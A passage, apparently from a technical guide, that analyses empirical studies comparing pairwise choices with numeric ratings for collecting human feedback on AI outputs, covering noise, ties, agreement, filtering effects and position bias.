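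The noise in the scores depends on how far apart the items were. If the gaps between items follow a bell curve, the error rates imply that one score was about 2.2 times as noisy as one comparison on circles and 1.3 times as noisy on piano notes. On ages, distances and spelling, one score was slightly less noisy than one comparison. A developer needs this ratio to apply the minimax theorem, and on three of the five tasks the ratio gives comparisons no advantage.

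### Chance, workload and ties

Some of the gaps in the table could be due to chance. If every answer is independent, the nine-point gap on piano notes is 2.3 times its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. The gaps on ages and distances are only a little more than one standard error, and the gap on spelling is less than half of one. The gap on circles is much harder to explain by chance, because it is 11 points and each worker judged 25 circles. The agreement across tasks is also some evidence for comparing, because all five would favour it only once in 32 times if the formats were equally good.

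The two groups differed in workload as well as format. All workers got 20 cents, but those who scored had twice as many questions. The median worker took 31 seconds to compare ages and almost nine minutes to count spelling mistakes. Tiredness or hurry may therefore explain some of the scoring errors. Some workers given the scoring version may also have quit. The answer counts imply that 63 workers compared search results and only 37 scored them, and that 61 compared taglines and 39 scored them. Chance alone would rarely produce such uneven splits. If the least patient workers quit the longer version, the measured scoring errors on those tasks are too low.

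The rule for ties matters too. Someone may see that one circle is slightly bigger than another but round both estimates to 30% of the box. The rule then treats the tie as a guess. If they had to choose the bigger circle instead, they would get some credit for seeing the difference.

The 2015 table includes standard deviations, and these make it possible to estimate how common ties were. Half-errors lie closer to the average than full errors and correct answers do, so they reduce the spread. If $m$ is the error rate and $s$ the standard deviation, the share of ties is

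$$t = 4(m - m^2 - s^2).$$

For circles, $m$ is 0.17 and $s$ is 0.31, so about 18% of the pairs were ties. The same calculation for the other tasks gives these estimates, which rounding in the published figures could shift by about three points:

| Task | Tied scores | Scoring error without ties | Comparing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle areas | 18% | 10% | 6% |
| Ages | almost none | 17% | 13% |
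| City distances | 6% | 18% | 17% |
| Spelling mistakes | 13% | 41% | 40% |
| Piano notes | 8% | 27% | 20% |

Leaving out the ties favours scoring, because tied pairs were probably among the hardest. Comparing still does better on every task, but the gap on circles shrinks from 11 points to 4, and the gaps on distances and spelling almost disappear. Much of the advantage on circles therefore seems to come from people giving two circles the same score, and less from people scoring them in the wrong order.

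The error rates also depend on which items were paired. Anyone can tell that a pensioner is older than a child, so a different set of photographs could have produced an error rate of 2% or 30%. In the circle task, a computer drew new circles at random for each worker, which spreads the difficulty evenly. But Shah and colleagues mention that some of the photographs had no link to the others even through a chain of comparisons, which suggests that everybody saw the same few pairings. The 13% and 17% may describe just five pairs of faces. This doesn't necessarily favour either format, since both used the same questions.

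### A test for any difference at all

Rastogi and colleagues later used the same data to test whether direct choices and converted scores follow the same pattern. They left out the circles, where no two workers had judged the same items. For each pair of items, their test compares how often one beats the other in the two sets of answers, then adds up the differences. It then pools the two sets and splits them at random many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that produce a total at least as large as the real one. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

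| Task | p-value |
|---|---|
| All six together | 0.003 |
| Ages | 0.001 |
| Taglines | 0.083 |
| Search results | 0.187 |
| Piano notes | 0.514 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.657 |
| City distances | 0.75 |

With 2,017 direct choices and 1,671 converted ones, the test showed a clear difference overall. But only the age task has a p-value below 0.05 on its own, and combining the other five p-values by Fisher's method gives about 0.35. The overall result therefore seems to depend heavily on the age task.

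Rastogi and colleagues suggest that the formats differ more on subjective tasks, since ages, taglines and search results have the lowest p-values. This is doubtful because a person's age is a matter of fact. The test may be more sensitive for the photographs, where each pairing would have collected many answers if workers saw only a few pairings. Ten piano notes can form 45 pairs, and workers made only 265 direct choices between them. This difference in sensitivity would also explain why the piano notes have a p-value of 0.514 despite a nine-point gap in accuracy. The test also can't show which format is better, since it never uses the true answers.

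### Absolute and relative judgment

Psychologists proposed a possible explanation for the advantage of comparing long before these experiments. People are bad at identifying a magnitude on its own, even when they can easily tell it apart from another.

Miller's (1956) review of the early evidence, *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, describes an experiment in which listeners heard tones between 100 and 8,000 hertz, one at a time, and gave each a number. After every answer they learned the correct one. With two or three different tones they made no mistakes, with four they made few, and with five or more they often confused them. However many tones there were, each answer conveyed at most about 2.5 bits of information, equivalent to identifying six tones perfectly.

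Other senses have similar limits. Miller gives 1.9 bits for saltiness, 2.3 for loudness, about 2.7 for area, and 3.25 for the position of a pointer between two marks. The average is 2.6 bits, or between six and seven categories. Error-free ratings on a seven-point scale would supply 2.8 bits, so a finer scale may not get more information from people when items differ in only one respect. The pointer experiment supports this, because people who could answer with any number from 0 to 100 did about as well as people who could choose only from the positions that occurred.

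The limit doesn't come from the ears or eyes. *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) describes an experiment in which spreading the tones further apart, from a range of 420–563 hertz to 363–652 hertz, hardly helped people identify them. In another, people could tell two neighbouring items apart almost perfectly when there were no others, but did much worse when the same two were part of a larger set.

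Earlier answers also influence later ones. People tend to judge an item as more similar to the previous one than it is, which psychologists call assimilation. Items from further back have a weaker effect in the opposite direction, called contrast. An annotator who has just read a terrible summary might therefore score the next one too low.

Stewart and colleagues explain these findings with a model in which people have no stable internal scale. People instead judge how much an item differs from the previous one, and combine this with what they learned about the previous item's correct answer. In this model, scoring an item means comparing it with one that is no longer there. Someone who compares two items directly has both in front of them and doesn't have to turn the difference into a number.

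Assimilation might also explain some of the ties in the circle task. Shah and colleagues converted scores from consecutive questions into comparisons. If the second estimate moves towards the first, a small difference can disappear when the worker rounds to a convenient number. Using consecutive answers from one person also helps scoring, because any constant bias cancels out. A developer who compares scores from different annotators on different days doesn't have that protection.

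The model is controversial. Brown, Marley and Lacouture objected that people become more accurate after a large jump from one item to the next, and that the model could predict this only by getting other effects wrong. Stewart, in *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, replied that the model does predict this when fitted to individual answers, although it underestimates the effect. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* later reported two experiments as evidence against the idea that people identify items by relative judgment. This dispute is about how people arrive at a number, while the explanation for Shah and colleagues' result depends only on the older finding that identifying one item is harder than telling two apart.

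### From circles to summaries

These experiments measure true error, but only on items whose answer is a single number. The two clearest advantages for comparing were on circles and piano notes, which are simple laboratory magnitudes, whereas summaries and chatbot replies differ in many respects at once. Miller points out that people can identify hundreds of faces and thousands of words, and that even one extra dimension helps. People identifying the position of a dot in a square conveyed 4.6 bits of information, compared with 3.25 for a position along a line. His limit of about seven categories therefore needn't hold for summaries.

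Comparing may also lose its advantage when people can't take in both items at once. The spelling task was the only one with true answers that required workers to read text, and the two formats had almost the same error rate on it. This makes sense because the only reliable way to tell which of two paragraphs has more mistakes is to count the mistakes in both, which means scoring each paragraph and comparing the scores. Checking two summaries of a bridge inspection against the twelve-page report may be similar, because an annotator has to find the errors in each summary before she can say which has more.

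Researchers could extend this kind of experiment to longer texts by planting a known number of factual errors in them. That would measure how well people find the errors, but not how well they judge whether a summary is clear or puts the right things first. Matters of taste have no correct answer to check against, so they need another standard. Checco and Demartini (2016), in *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars*, had 600 people judge ten paintings in three formats, then asked each person which of the three resulting rankings came closest to their own preferences.

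## The same outputs judged twice: ratings against pairwise choices

For most chatbot replies there is no true answer to check people's judgments against. Researchers can still collect both ratings and pairwise choices for the same outputs, then measure how often the two formats lead to different verdicts and in which format people agree more with each other or with their own earlier answers.

### How often the formats conflict

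Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected two kinds of feedback on 500 pairs of replies from the language model Alpaca-7B. One group of 13 Mechanical Turk workers scored the replies one at a time from 1 to 7. Another group of 13 saw them in pairs and picked the better one or declared a tie. Four workers judged each item, and the researchers combined three of their answers into one verdict. They turned the scores into choices, so that a 5 against a 4 counted as choosing the reply that scored 5.

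The two verdicts differed for 59.4% of the pairs. (The paper's introduction gives 58%, but according to its tables that is the figure for GPT-3.5-Turbo, an AI judge that did the same tasks.) The human answers break down like this:

| | Choice: tie | Choice: first reply | Choice: second reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: tie | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings: first reply higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
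| Ratings: second reply higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Only 14.2% of the pairs are outright reversals, in which one reply scored higher but the other won the direct choice. In 27.5% of the pairs, only the scores were tied, and in 17.5%, only the direct choice was. Three quarters of the conflicts therefore involve a tie in just one format. Scores could easily tie because workers rated about four fifths of the replies above 4 and gave many of them the top score of 7. In a related test, the researchers also rounded the average of three scores to a whole number. If they did the same here, averages of 5.67 and 6.33 would both have become 6.

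With three possible verdicts, even two unrelated sets of answers would often differ. If the ratings and choices had nothing to do with each other but kept the frequencies in the table, they would match with probability

$$0.408 \times 0.309 + 0.291 \times 0.320 + 0.300 \times 0.371 \approx 0.33.$$

Chance alone would thus produce 67% disagreement, not far above the 59.4% that Bansal and colleagues found. Cohen's kappa between the formats is only about 0.11. Agreement is better among the pairs for which both formats produced a winner, with the same winner in 66% of them compared with the 50% expected by chance.

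People disagreed a lot even within a single format, so these figures don't necessarily show that ratings and choices measure different things. Bansal and colleagues compared one worker's choice with the majority of three others, counting half a point when only one side was a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Under the same rule, agreement between the ratings and the choices was 63.1%. Changing the format therefore affected the answers about as much as changing the person. The two percentages aren't quite comparable, because a verdict from three people should be steadier than one person's answer, so the format may still have had some effect.

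### Whether people judge by different standards

Bansal and colleagues suggest that people attend to different qualities when they score a reply than when they choose between two. They asked annotators to explain their answers for 50 of the instructions. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about the word "peeling", with two people in it and between 15 and 30 words. Both replies broke these rules. The annotators who gave scores listed the violations, and the first reply scored 4 and the second scored 2. But two of the three annotators who compared the replies preferred the second, and one of them called the first "kind of boring in comparison".

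One possible reason is that someone who sees a single reply can compare it only with the instruction. When two replies both break the instruction, it no longer helps people choose between them, so they judge by other qualities. In that case neither judgment is a mistake. A developer who wants a model to follow instructions should trust the scores for this pair, while one who wants lively text might prefer the choice. Collecting both formats shows that they conflict, but not which is right.

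However, the evidence for different standards is thin. Different people gave the scores and the choices, so the explanations may reflect personal tastes. The direction of the effect is also inconsistent. In one pair mentioned in the paper's abstract, annotators scored the denser reply higher but went by accuracy when choosing.

In a further test, Bansal and colleagues collected scores for replies shown side by side and converted them into choices. In 58% of 500 pairs, these choices disagreed with the scores given to the replies separately, even though both sets of scores used the same scale from 1 to 7. Seeing the alternative may have changed how people judged, or the scores may have been noisy. A second round of separate scores would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

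In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (Wolfert, Girard and colleagues, 2021), 100 participants watched videos of a computer-generated figure that moved its hands while speaking. Each participant rated how human-like the figure was from 1 to 5 and, in another part of the study, picked the more human-like of two videos. About half did the ratings first. The rank correlation between the average results in the two formats (Kendall's tau) was 0.46, so roughly 73% of pairs of videos were in the same order in both.

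This sounds like a sizeable conflict, but two noisy measurements of the same thing can't correlate perfectly. The highest correlation to expect is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Wolfert and colleagues put the reliability of an average of 12 people at 0.62 for ratings and 0.77 for choices, so the limit is

$$\sqrt{0.62 \times 0.77} \approx 0.69.$$

For data that follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.69 corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.49, which is almost the same as the observed 0.46. Noise alone would therefore explain most of the conflict between the formats in this study, though the estimate is rough and the margin of error (0.35 to 0.57) allows for some real difference between them.

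Agreement can be much closer when people give both answers in one sitting. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, annotators scored two chatbot replies on five-point scales and then said which was better and by how much. The strength of the preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. The procedure probably explains part of this agreement. Annotators may have matched their preferences to the scores they had just given, and the researchers left out the most unusual answers before calculating the preferences.

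How replies are presented can matter more than whether people rate them or choose between them. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), people judged pairs of chatbot replies that they either read or heard. About nine people in each group scored each reply. Although the words were identical, readers and listeners gave the higher average score to the same reply for only 53 of 100 prompts, hardly more than chance.

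### In which format people agree more

A common argument for comparisons is that they make people more consistent. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on German talks machine-translated into English. They recruited university students fluent in both languages. Sixteen rated 800 translations from 1 to 5, and fourteen judged the same translations in 400 pairs. A quarter of the material came up twice, so the researchers could also measure test-retest agreement.

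In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), fifteen experts on Chinese painting judged 150 works for brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. Each expert scored 50 paintings from 1 to 5 and compared 612 pairs of them on each quality. The study measures agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the experts rank the paintings identically. Broukhim and colleagues also collected both ratings and pairwise choices from the same people, who scored each reply on a slider from 1 to 100 and then chose a winner or declared a tie.

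| Material and measure | Ratings | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Translations, alpha between people | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Translations, alpha between a person's first and second answers | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Gestures, weighted kappa | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Gestures, reliability of an average of 12 people | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Paintings, Kendall's W | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Chatbot replies as text, alpha | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Chatbot replies as audio, alpha | 0.32 | 0.16 |

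Pairwise choices did clearly better than ratings for gestures and paintings, but no better for translations and chatbot replies. In the translation study, choices were more self-consistent than ratings, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16). The study had only thirty participants, and they varied a lot in both groups.

Alpha for scores also rises when some outputs are plainly good and others plainly bad, whereas agreement on choices depends only on the difference between the two outputs in each pair. In the chatbot study, both replies in a pair answered the same prompt, and people might agree that one prompt got two excellent replies and another got two poor ones without agreeing on which reply was better in either pair. This would favour the ratings. The translation study had a bias in the other direction, because Kreutzer and colleagues picked pairs that differed strongly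 in quality according to an automatic measure, which should have made choosing easier.

For the paintings, the choices drew on more judgments than the ratings did. An expert gave each painting one score per quality but compared it with about 24 others, and the researchers combined all these comparisons into a ranking. Combining them partly cancels out random errors, which can't happen with a single score. A five-point scale also forces many of the 50 paintings to tie. Zhao and colleagues report that choices still had an advantage over ratings when both formats had the same number of judgments. They also found that the advantage was largest for the more subjective qualities, such as artistic conception.

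A smaller study had a similar result. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight people judged how well captions matched pictures, and on average they agreed more when they compared than when they rated. AI judges can show a similar pattern. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), two language models agreed on the better of two texts 75% of the time when the researchers derived the choice from separate scores, and 88% of the time when the models compared the texts directly in both orders.

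Higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean fewer mistakes, because seeing two paintings side by side could also strengthen a shared bias, such as a preference for the larger one. In the painting study, the experts also sorted works into high, medium and low quality by discussion, which provides a partial check, though these levels are still opinions. The ranking from pairwise choices put 92% of triplets (one painting from each level) in the order of these levels, compared with 86% for the ranking from scores.

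### Rating faults and what standardising repairs

Ratings have some faults that comparisons avoid. People use a scale differently, so one annotator's 5 may be another's 7. They can also become stricter or more lenient as they work, or crowd their scores at one end.

A common remedy is to standardise each person's scores by subtracting that person's average and dividing by the standard deviation:

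$$z = \frac{\text{score} - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}.$$

Here three annotators have rated the same four summaries, with the standardised score in brackets:

| | Summary A | Summary B | Summary C | Summary D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 1 (−1.3) | 3 (−0.4) | 5 (0.4) | 7 (1.3) |
| Second annotator | 4 (−1.3) | 5 (−0.4) | 6 (0.4) | 7 (1.3) |
| Third annotator | 6 (−1.7) | 7 (0.6) | 7 (0.6) | 7 (0.6) |

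The first two annotators gave very different scores but had the same opinion, and standardising makes their scores identical. The third gave three of the summaries the top score, and neither standardising nor any other formula can recover an order from those equal scores.

Standardising doesn't remove drift either. If an annotator becomes a point stricter halfway through, using one average for the whole job still leaves the early summaries scored too high relative to the later ones. Using a separate average for each session would fix this only if every session contained equally good summaries. For the same reason, standardising can hide real differences in quality when annotators judge different material. Someone who gets ten excellent summaries ends up with an average of 0, just like someone who gets ten terrible ones.

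When Kreutzer and colleagues standardised each rater's scores, alpha between raters rose from 0.23 to 0.28, slightly above the 0.24 for pairwise choices. The ratio of observed to expected disagreement fell from 0.77 to 0.72, about 7%. Differences in average strictness and in the spread of scores therefore explain only a small part of why people disagreed about the translations. The rest must come from random error, real differences of opinion, or uneven use of the scale. A person's own first and second ratings had an alpha of only 0.40, which standardising doesn't change, so random error was large.

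Removing unreliable people raised agreement more. When the researchers kept only the eight most self-consistent of the sixteen raters, alpha between them rose to 0.51. Doing the same for pairwise choices left five of fourteen people, with an alpha of 0.39. The researchers used a different cut-off for each format, so this doesn't show that ratings are more reliable, but it suggests that much of the disagreement came from people whose own judgments were inconsistent.

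There is little evidence that scores drift within a short session. Broukhim and colleagues found no change in average scores over 20 trials, even though people worked faster towards the end. This is weak evidence about professional annotators, who may work for weeks.

Differences in how people use a rating scale can be useful. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) studies a simple model in which everyone agrees on the order of the items, and each person approves of all items above a private threshold. If two summaries are worth 0.60 and 0.65, only someone with a threshold between these values will approve of just the second. If everyone has a threshold of 0.50, everyone approves of both, and adding raters cannot show which is better. Training annotators to use a scale in exactly the same way could therefore raise agreement but lose information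 about the order.

Villemaud and colleagues prove that, even with varied thresholds, learning a nearly perfect ranking of $n$ items from approvals takes a number of raters proportional to $n^2$, because some neighbouring items are so close together that a random threshold seldom falls between them. With pairwise comparisons, about $n \log n$ answers are enough. For 100 items, ignoring constant factors, that is 10,000 raters versus roughly 660 comparisons. The comparison figure is optimistic, though, because the model assumes that anyone can order any two items without error, and real people would often get the closest pairs wrong.

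### How filtering raises agreement

Researchers sometimes remove disagreements before calculating the agreement figures they publish. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, three to five annotators compared each pair of replies on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale had no zero, so annotators had to prefer one reply unless neither was valid. Cohen's kappa, weighted so that large disagreements counted more, was 0.489 for the raw answers.

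Wang and colleagues then kept the three most similar answers for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs in which even these were more than two points apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. They also removed pairs whose average preference rounded to zero, another 22%, and kappa rose to 0.878. They report all three values, but a reader who sees only the last one would think that annotators agreed almost perfectly.

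Keeping the three most similar answers raises agreement even if the answers are random. If five annotators chose between −1 and 1 by tossing coins, at least three would always match, so the answers kept would always be unanimous. With more varied answers the effect is weaker but still present. For example, if five people answer −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2, the three most similar answers are 1, 2 and 2, and the answers of the two people who preferred the first reply are dropped.

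This also affects a well-known result from the same data. Wang and colleagues found that when two replies had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. They conclude that choices can reveal differences too fine for a five-point scale. That is plausible, since two replies can both deserve a 3 without being equally good. But annotators couldn't declare a tie, and if everyone had chosen −1 or 1 at random, the filtered answers would still have been unanimous in 25% of cases with three annotators, 62.5% with four and 100% with five. The procedure could therefore account for some or even all of the 45.5%.

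Filtering can still make sense for training, because a developer may prefer fewer, clearer examples. But it also removes the pairs on which people's tastes differ, so a model trained on the rest gets no information about those differences.

### Adding strength to a choice

Ratings show how much better a person finds one reply than another, which a choice between the two does not. Broukhim and colleagues collected both ratings and choices from each person. Readers who named a winner had rated it on average 41.7 points higher than the other reply on a 100-point scale, but half of these gaps were below 34. A choice alone would record a gap of 20 and a gap of 80 in the same way. Among listeners who named a winner, the average gap was smaller, at 27.9 points.

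Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that this missing information can lead a developer to choose the wrong model. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error in its answer to one prompt, and the correction is worth 100 to the user. A second model does slightly better on two other prompts, and each improvement is worth 0.2. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although the first is far more valuable to the user.

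No training method can always find the best model from pairwise choices alone. In the proof, two developers agree on the better reply to every prompt but care about different prompts. Their annotators would make identical choices, so any method would select the same model for both developers, which would be the wrong model for one of them. This holds for any number of choices, even if nobody makes a mistake.

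Whitfill and Slocum propose asking people how much they would pay to get the better reply instead of the worse one. They collected more than 25,000 such prices from five annotators, who reported that this took about 6–10% longer than choosing alone. The format combines a pairwise choice with a numerical rating of the difference. Because people differ in how freely they spend imaginary money, the researchers divided each person's prices by that person's standard deviation. Standardising in this way also removes any real differences in how much people care about good answers.

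They tested the idea with pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. Annotators gave choices and prices for each prompt, then said which model they preferred overall. A method that used the prices selected a model the annotator liked at least as much as the other 90% of the time, compared with 83% for a method that used only choices. In the 48 of 401 cases where the two methods selected different models, the figures were 92% with prices and 33% with only choices. These add up to more than 100% because some annotators liked both models equally. No money changed hands, and the same people supplied the prices and the final verdict. The experiment therefore shows that the prices usually matched people's overall opinions, which may be mistaken.

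*HelpSteer2-Preference* also compares the two formats, and its annotators recorded how strongly they preferred a reply. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on each format and checked them on RewardBench, a collection of about 3,000 pairs with a known preferred reply. A model trained on helpfulness scores reached 93.0%, compared with 91.5% for one trained on plain choices. Giving strong preferences more weight raised the second figure to 92.7%, and the remaining 0.3-point gap could easily be chance. Training first on the scores and then on the weighted choices gave 93.7%, so the two formats seem to contain partly different information.

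Comparisons alone don't show how good the best painting is, so scores are also useful for fixing the scale. Zhao and colleagues used their experts' choices to order the paintings, and used a few paintings that all the experts had scored similarly as anchors for the scale. Two statistical methods for turning the same choices into scores differed by an average of 0.28 points on the five-point scale without these anchors and 0.16 points with them.

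### Testing the formats by the models they train

If neither format is known to be right, a developer might train one model on ratings and another on choices and compare them. Kreutzer and colleagues did this for translation and found a small advantage for ratings, even though people had agreed about equally well in both formats. The original system scored 27.0 on BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. Training with a reward model based on choices raised the score to 27.8, and training with one based on standardised ratings raised it to 28.1. One reason may be that each pair of translations yielded two ratings but only one choice, so the ratings-based reward model had more data to learn from.

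How well a chatbot does in a test can depend on whether people score its replies or choose between them. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, both supplied by GPT-3.5-Turbo. Alpaca-7B then wrote 64 replies to each of 553 new instructions, and the researchers kept each reward model's highest-scoring reply. People judged these replies against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. When people chose directly between replies, the choice-trained model's selections won 45.1% of the time, the score-trained model's 39.2%, and randomly picked replies 33.9%. When people scored each reply separately, the choice-trained model no longer had a clear lead, as its selections improved on random picks by 4.3 points and the score-trained model's by 5.0.

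Bansal and colleagues conclude that each test format favours the model trained on the same format. Their human data support only half of this, because the score-trained model's 0.7-point lead is well within the range of chance. The pattern was clearer when they used a different kind of reward model and GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge. The score-trained version then won 47.7% to 42.0% when the judge gave scores, and lost 43.9% to 47.3% when the judge chose between pairs. The pattern didn't hold on RewardBench, which consists of pairs, because the reward model trained on scores did at least as well as those trained only on choices.

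A developer who collects choices and also tests with them may therefore overestimate the advantage of choices over ratings. Testing with both formats would reveal this, but if the results conflict, the developer must again decide which to believe. BLEU avoids the problem because it requires no new human judgments. However, it suits translation better than most tasks. Two good summaries of the bridge report, for example, may share few word sequences.

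## Repeated and reversed pairs: near-ties and position effects

Ratings and choices conflict partly because people don't always give the same answer twice, even in the same format. For pairwise comparisons, researchers can measure this by showing a person the same pair again after a delay. They can also swap the two outputs to check whether the person tends to pick the one on the left or the one shown first.

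### Ten people, three days apart

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), a study of assistants that remember facts about their users, includes a small repeat test. The study's 87 participants took questions from their own ChatGPT histories and compared two replies to each, one written with access to their personal details and one without. They could call either reply "much better" or "slightly better", or say the two were about the same. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

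| First answer | Preferred the same reply again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Random choices would agree half the time, so 68% agreement is only 18 percentage points above chance. The pairs were probably also easier than average, because the researchers had selected those in which the personal details changed the reply most.

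To turn this figure into an error rate, suppose that a person has a stable preference for one of the replies, and that each time she answers she picks the other by mistake with probability $e$. Her two answers match if both are right or both are wrong, so the share of matching answers is

$$s = (1-e)^2 + e^2, \quad \text{which gives} \quad e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2s-1}}{2}.$$

With $s = 0.68$, the square root is 0.6 and the error rate $e$ is 0.20. The same calculation gives 15% for strong preferences and 29% for slight ones. An error here is an answer that departs from the person's own stable preference.

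The researchers also trained a reward model that predicted strong preferences correctly 72.8% of the time, which they describe as approaching the test-retest figure of 73.9%. The formula implies that a model could score higher than 73.9%. When a person answers twice, either answer can be a mistake, but a model that always predicted her stable preference would miss only when she made a mistake. With an error rate of 15%, it would match 85% of her answers.

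### How far to trust the 20%

The calculation uses the same error rate for every pair, although some pairs are surely harder than others. Suppose 36% of the pairs were so clear that nobody made a mistake, and people chose at random on the other 64%. They would repeat their choice on all of the first group and half of the second, which again gives 68%, but their average error rate would be 32%. This is the highest average error rate possible if nobody is wrong more often than right on any pair, so the true average could be anywhere from 20% to 32%.

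The two answers also may not be independent. The estimated error rate will be too low if people remember their first answer and repeat it, and too high if they change their minds for good reasons. Repeating a pair doesn't reveal a bias that affects both answers in the same way. In this study, extra headings and greater length were the two strongest predictors of which reply people preferred, and that preference could reflect considered taste or superficial judgment.

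None of the 75 first answers was a tie, but people could say "about the same" the second time, and the study's definition of agreement appears to count that as a mismatch. If 12 of the 24 mismatches were ties, only 12 of the other 63 choices were reversals, and the error rate falls to 11%.

The sample is also small. Allowing for chance alone, the 68% could be anywhere from about 57% to 79%, which corresponds to error rates from 31% down to 12%. The real range is wider because all the answers came from ten people. The gap between strong and slight preferences is only 1.4 times its standard error, so it could be chance, though it is in the direction the Boltzmann model predicts. The researchers found slight preferences too inconsistent to use and built their model from 291 strong ones. Kreutzer and colleagues' translation raters also repeated some of their choices and were only moderately consistent.

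### Swapping the order

When two outputs change places, a person may change her choice by accident or because she favours a position. The direction of the changes separates these causes. Let $p_1$ be the probability that she picks the better output when it comes first, and $p_2$ the probability that she picks it when it comes second. If she sees the pair once in each order, then

$$P(\text{first both times}) - P(\text{second both times}) = p_1(1-p_2) - (1-p_1)p_2 = p_1 - p_2.$$

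Accidental slips are equally likely in both directions and cancel out. The difference that remains is the position effect.

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, had 75 Mechanical Turk workers each judge 15 pairs of AI-written answers in both orders and name a winner every time. The researchers measured how often workers picked the first position both times and how often they picked the second both times, but reported only the higher rate, which averaged 20%. Tossing a coin would give 25% for each position.

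Koo and colleagues interpret the 20% as a position bias, smaller than that of most AI judges, but ordinary mistakes could explain all of it. A person who ignores position and errs with probability $e$ picks the first output both times with probability $e(1-e)$, which is 0.20 when $e$ is 0.28. The missing figure is how often workers picked the second output both times. If it is also close to 20%, the workers favoured neither position, and if it is close to zero, they strongly favoured the first.

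People seem much more consistent in *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), a study of ten Indian languages. Annotators used their phones to compare replies from 30 models and could declare a tie. The researchers repeated about 2,000 pairs in reverse order, and the verdict stayed the same in over 90% of them.

Elsewhere in that study, a verdict is the majority vote of three annotators. If this is also true of the repeated pairs, individual annotators were less consistent than 90% suggests. Leaving ties aside, a majority of three is wrong with probability $3e^2 - 2e^3$, where $e$ is one annotator's error rate. For two majority verdicts to match 90% of the time, this probability must be about 5%, which makes $e$ about 14%. A single annotator would then have repeated her choice on about 76% of pairs. The pairs were also fairly easy, because the study compared every model with every other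 model in its language, including some that could barely handle the language.

This correction brings the human results closer together. People keep their original choice on about 76% of pairs in the Indian study, 68% in the study of personalised assistants, and between 60% and 80% in Koo and colleagues' test.

### A slight lean or a few careless workers

Large datasets seldom repeat pairs in reverse, but they show how often annotators preferred the reply in each position. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues found that annotators preferred the second reply in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. They suggest that the reply annotators read last may have made a stronger impression, or that better models may have written more of the second replies.

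In their scores for individual replies, annotators also rated the second reply higher more often than the first (39.3% of pairs versus 33.9%). This is consistent with the second replies being better, but it isn't conclusive, because annotators gave the scores just before they chose and position could have influenced both.

The same uncertainty affects Zhao and colleagues' study of Chinese paintings. Every expert chose painting A more often than painting B, with individual rates ranging from 52.8% to 70.0% of pairs. This would be strong evidence of a position effect if the paintings were ordered at random, but not if the better one tended to be listed first.

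An average position bias can also hide which workers cause it. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators*, estimated each crowd worker's bias separately. In their model, an answer depends on the difference in quality between the two items, random noise, and a personal constant for the side the worker favours, which is zero for most workers. They flagged the others with a method that aims to keep false alarms to about 10% of the people it flags.

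| Question | Workers | Comparisons | Workers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which person is older? | 94 | 14,011 | 17 |
| Which text is harder to read? | 346 | 8,000 | 6 |
| Which university is more attractive? | 340 | 8,823 | 36 |

Half of the 36 people flagged in the university task clicked the same side every time, one of them 148 times in a row. In a fourth task, on image quality, 13 of the 20 workers flagged for one image had clicked only left. Xu and colleagues went back to the website and found that it preselected the left button.

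Counting how often workers pick each side isn't enough to identify those who choose by position. In the reading task, two people each picked the left text six times out of six. One agreed with the overall ranking on five of those pairs and the other on only three, and the method flagged only the second. The first may have been shown six pairs with the harder text on the left.

The 18 people who always clicked one side in the university task gave 675 answers, 567 for the left and 108 for the right. Even if everyone else's answers had split evenly, the left would have led by 5.2 percentage points overall. The second reply's lead in *HelpSteer2-Preference* is about the same size, so a lead of five points could mean that everyone leans slightly toward one side or that one worker in twenty isn't reading. A developer can fix the second problem by removing those workers, but not the first.

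### What a random order cures

If a computer shuffles the two replies before each judgment, a position effect can't systematically favour one model. Suppose careful annotators pick the better reply 80% of the time, and 10% of all judgments come from people who always click left. The better reply then wins 82% of the time if it is always on the left, 72% if it is always on the right, and 77% if the order is random.

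Shuffling turns the bias into noise but doesn't restore the lost information. A comparison with a 23% error rate supplies 0.22 bits, instead of the 0.28 bits it would supply without the careless workers. If only one person judges a pair, the order of the two items can still make the result wrong. Showing each pair equally often in both orders removes more of the effect but requires extra judgments.

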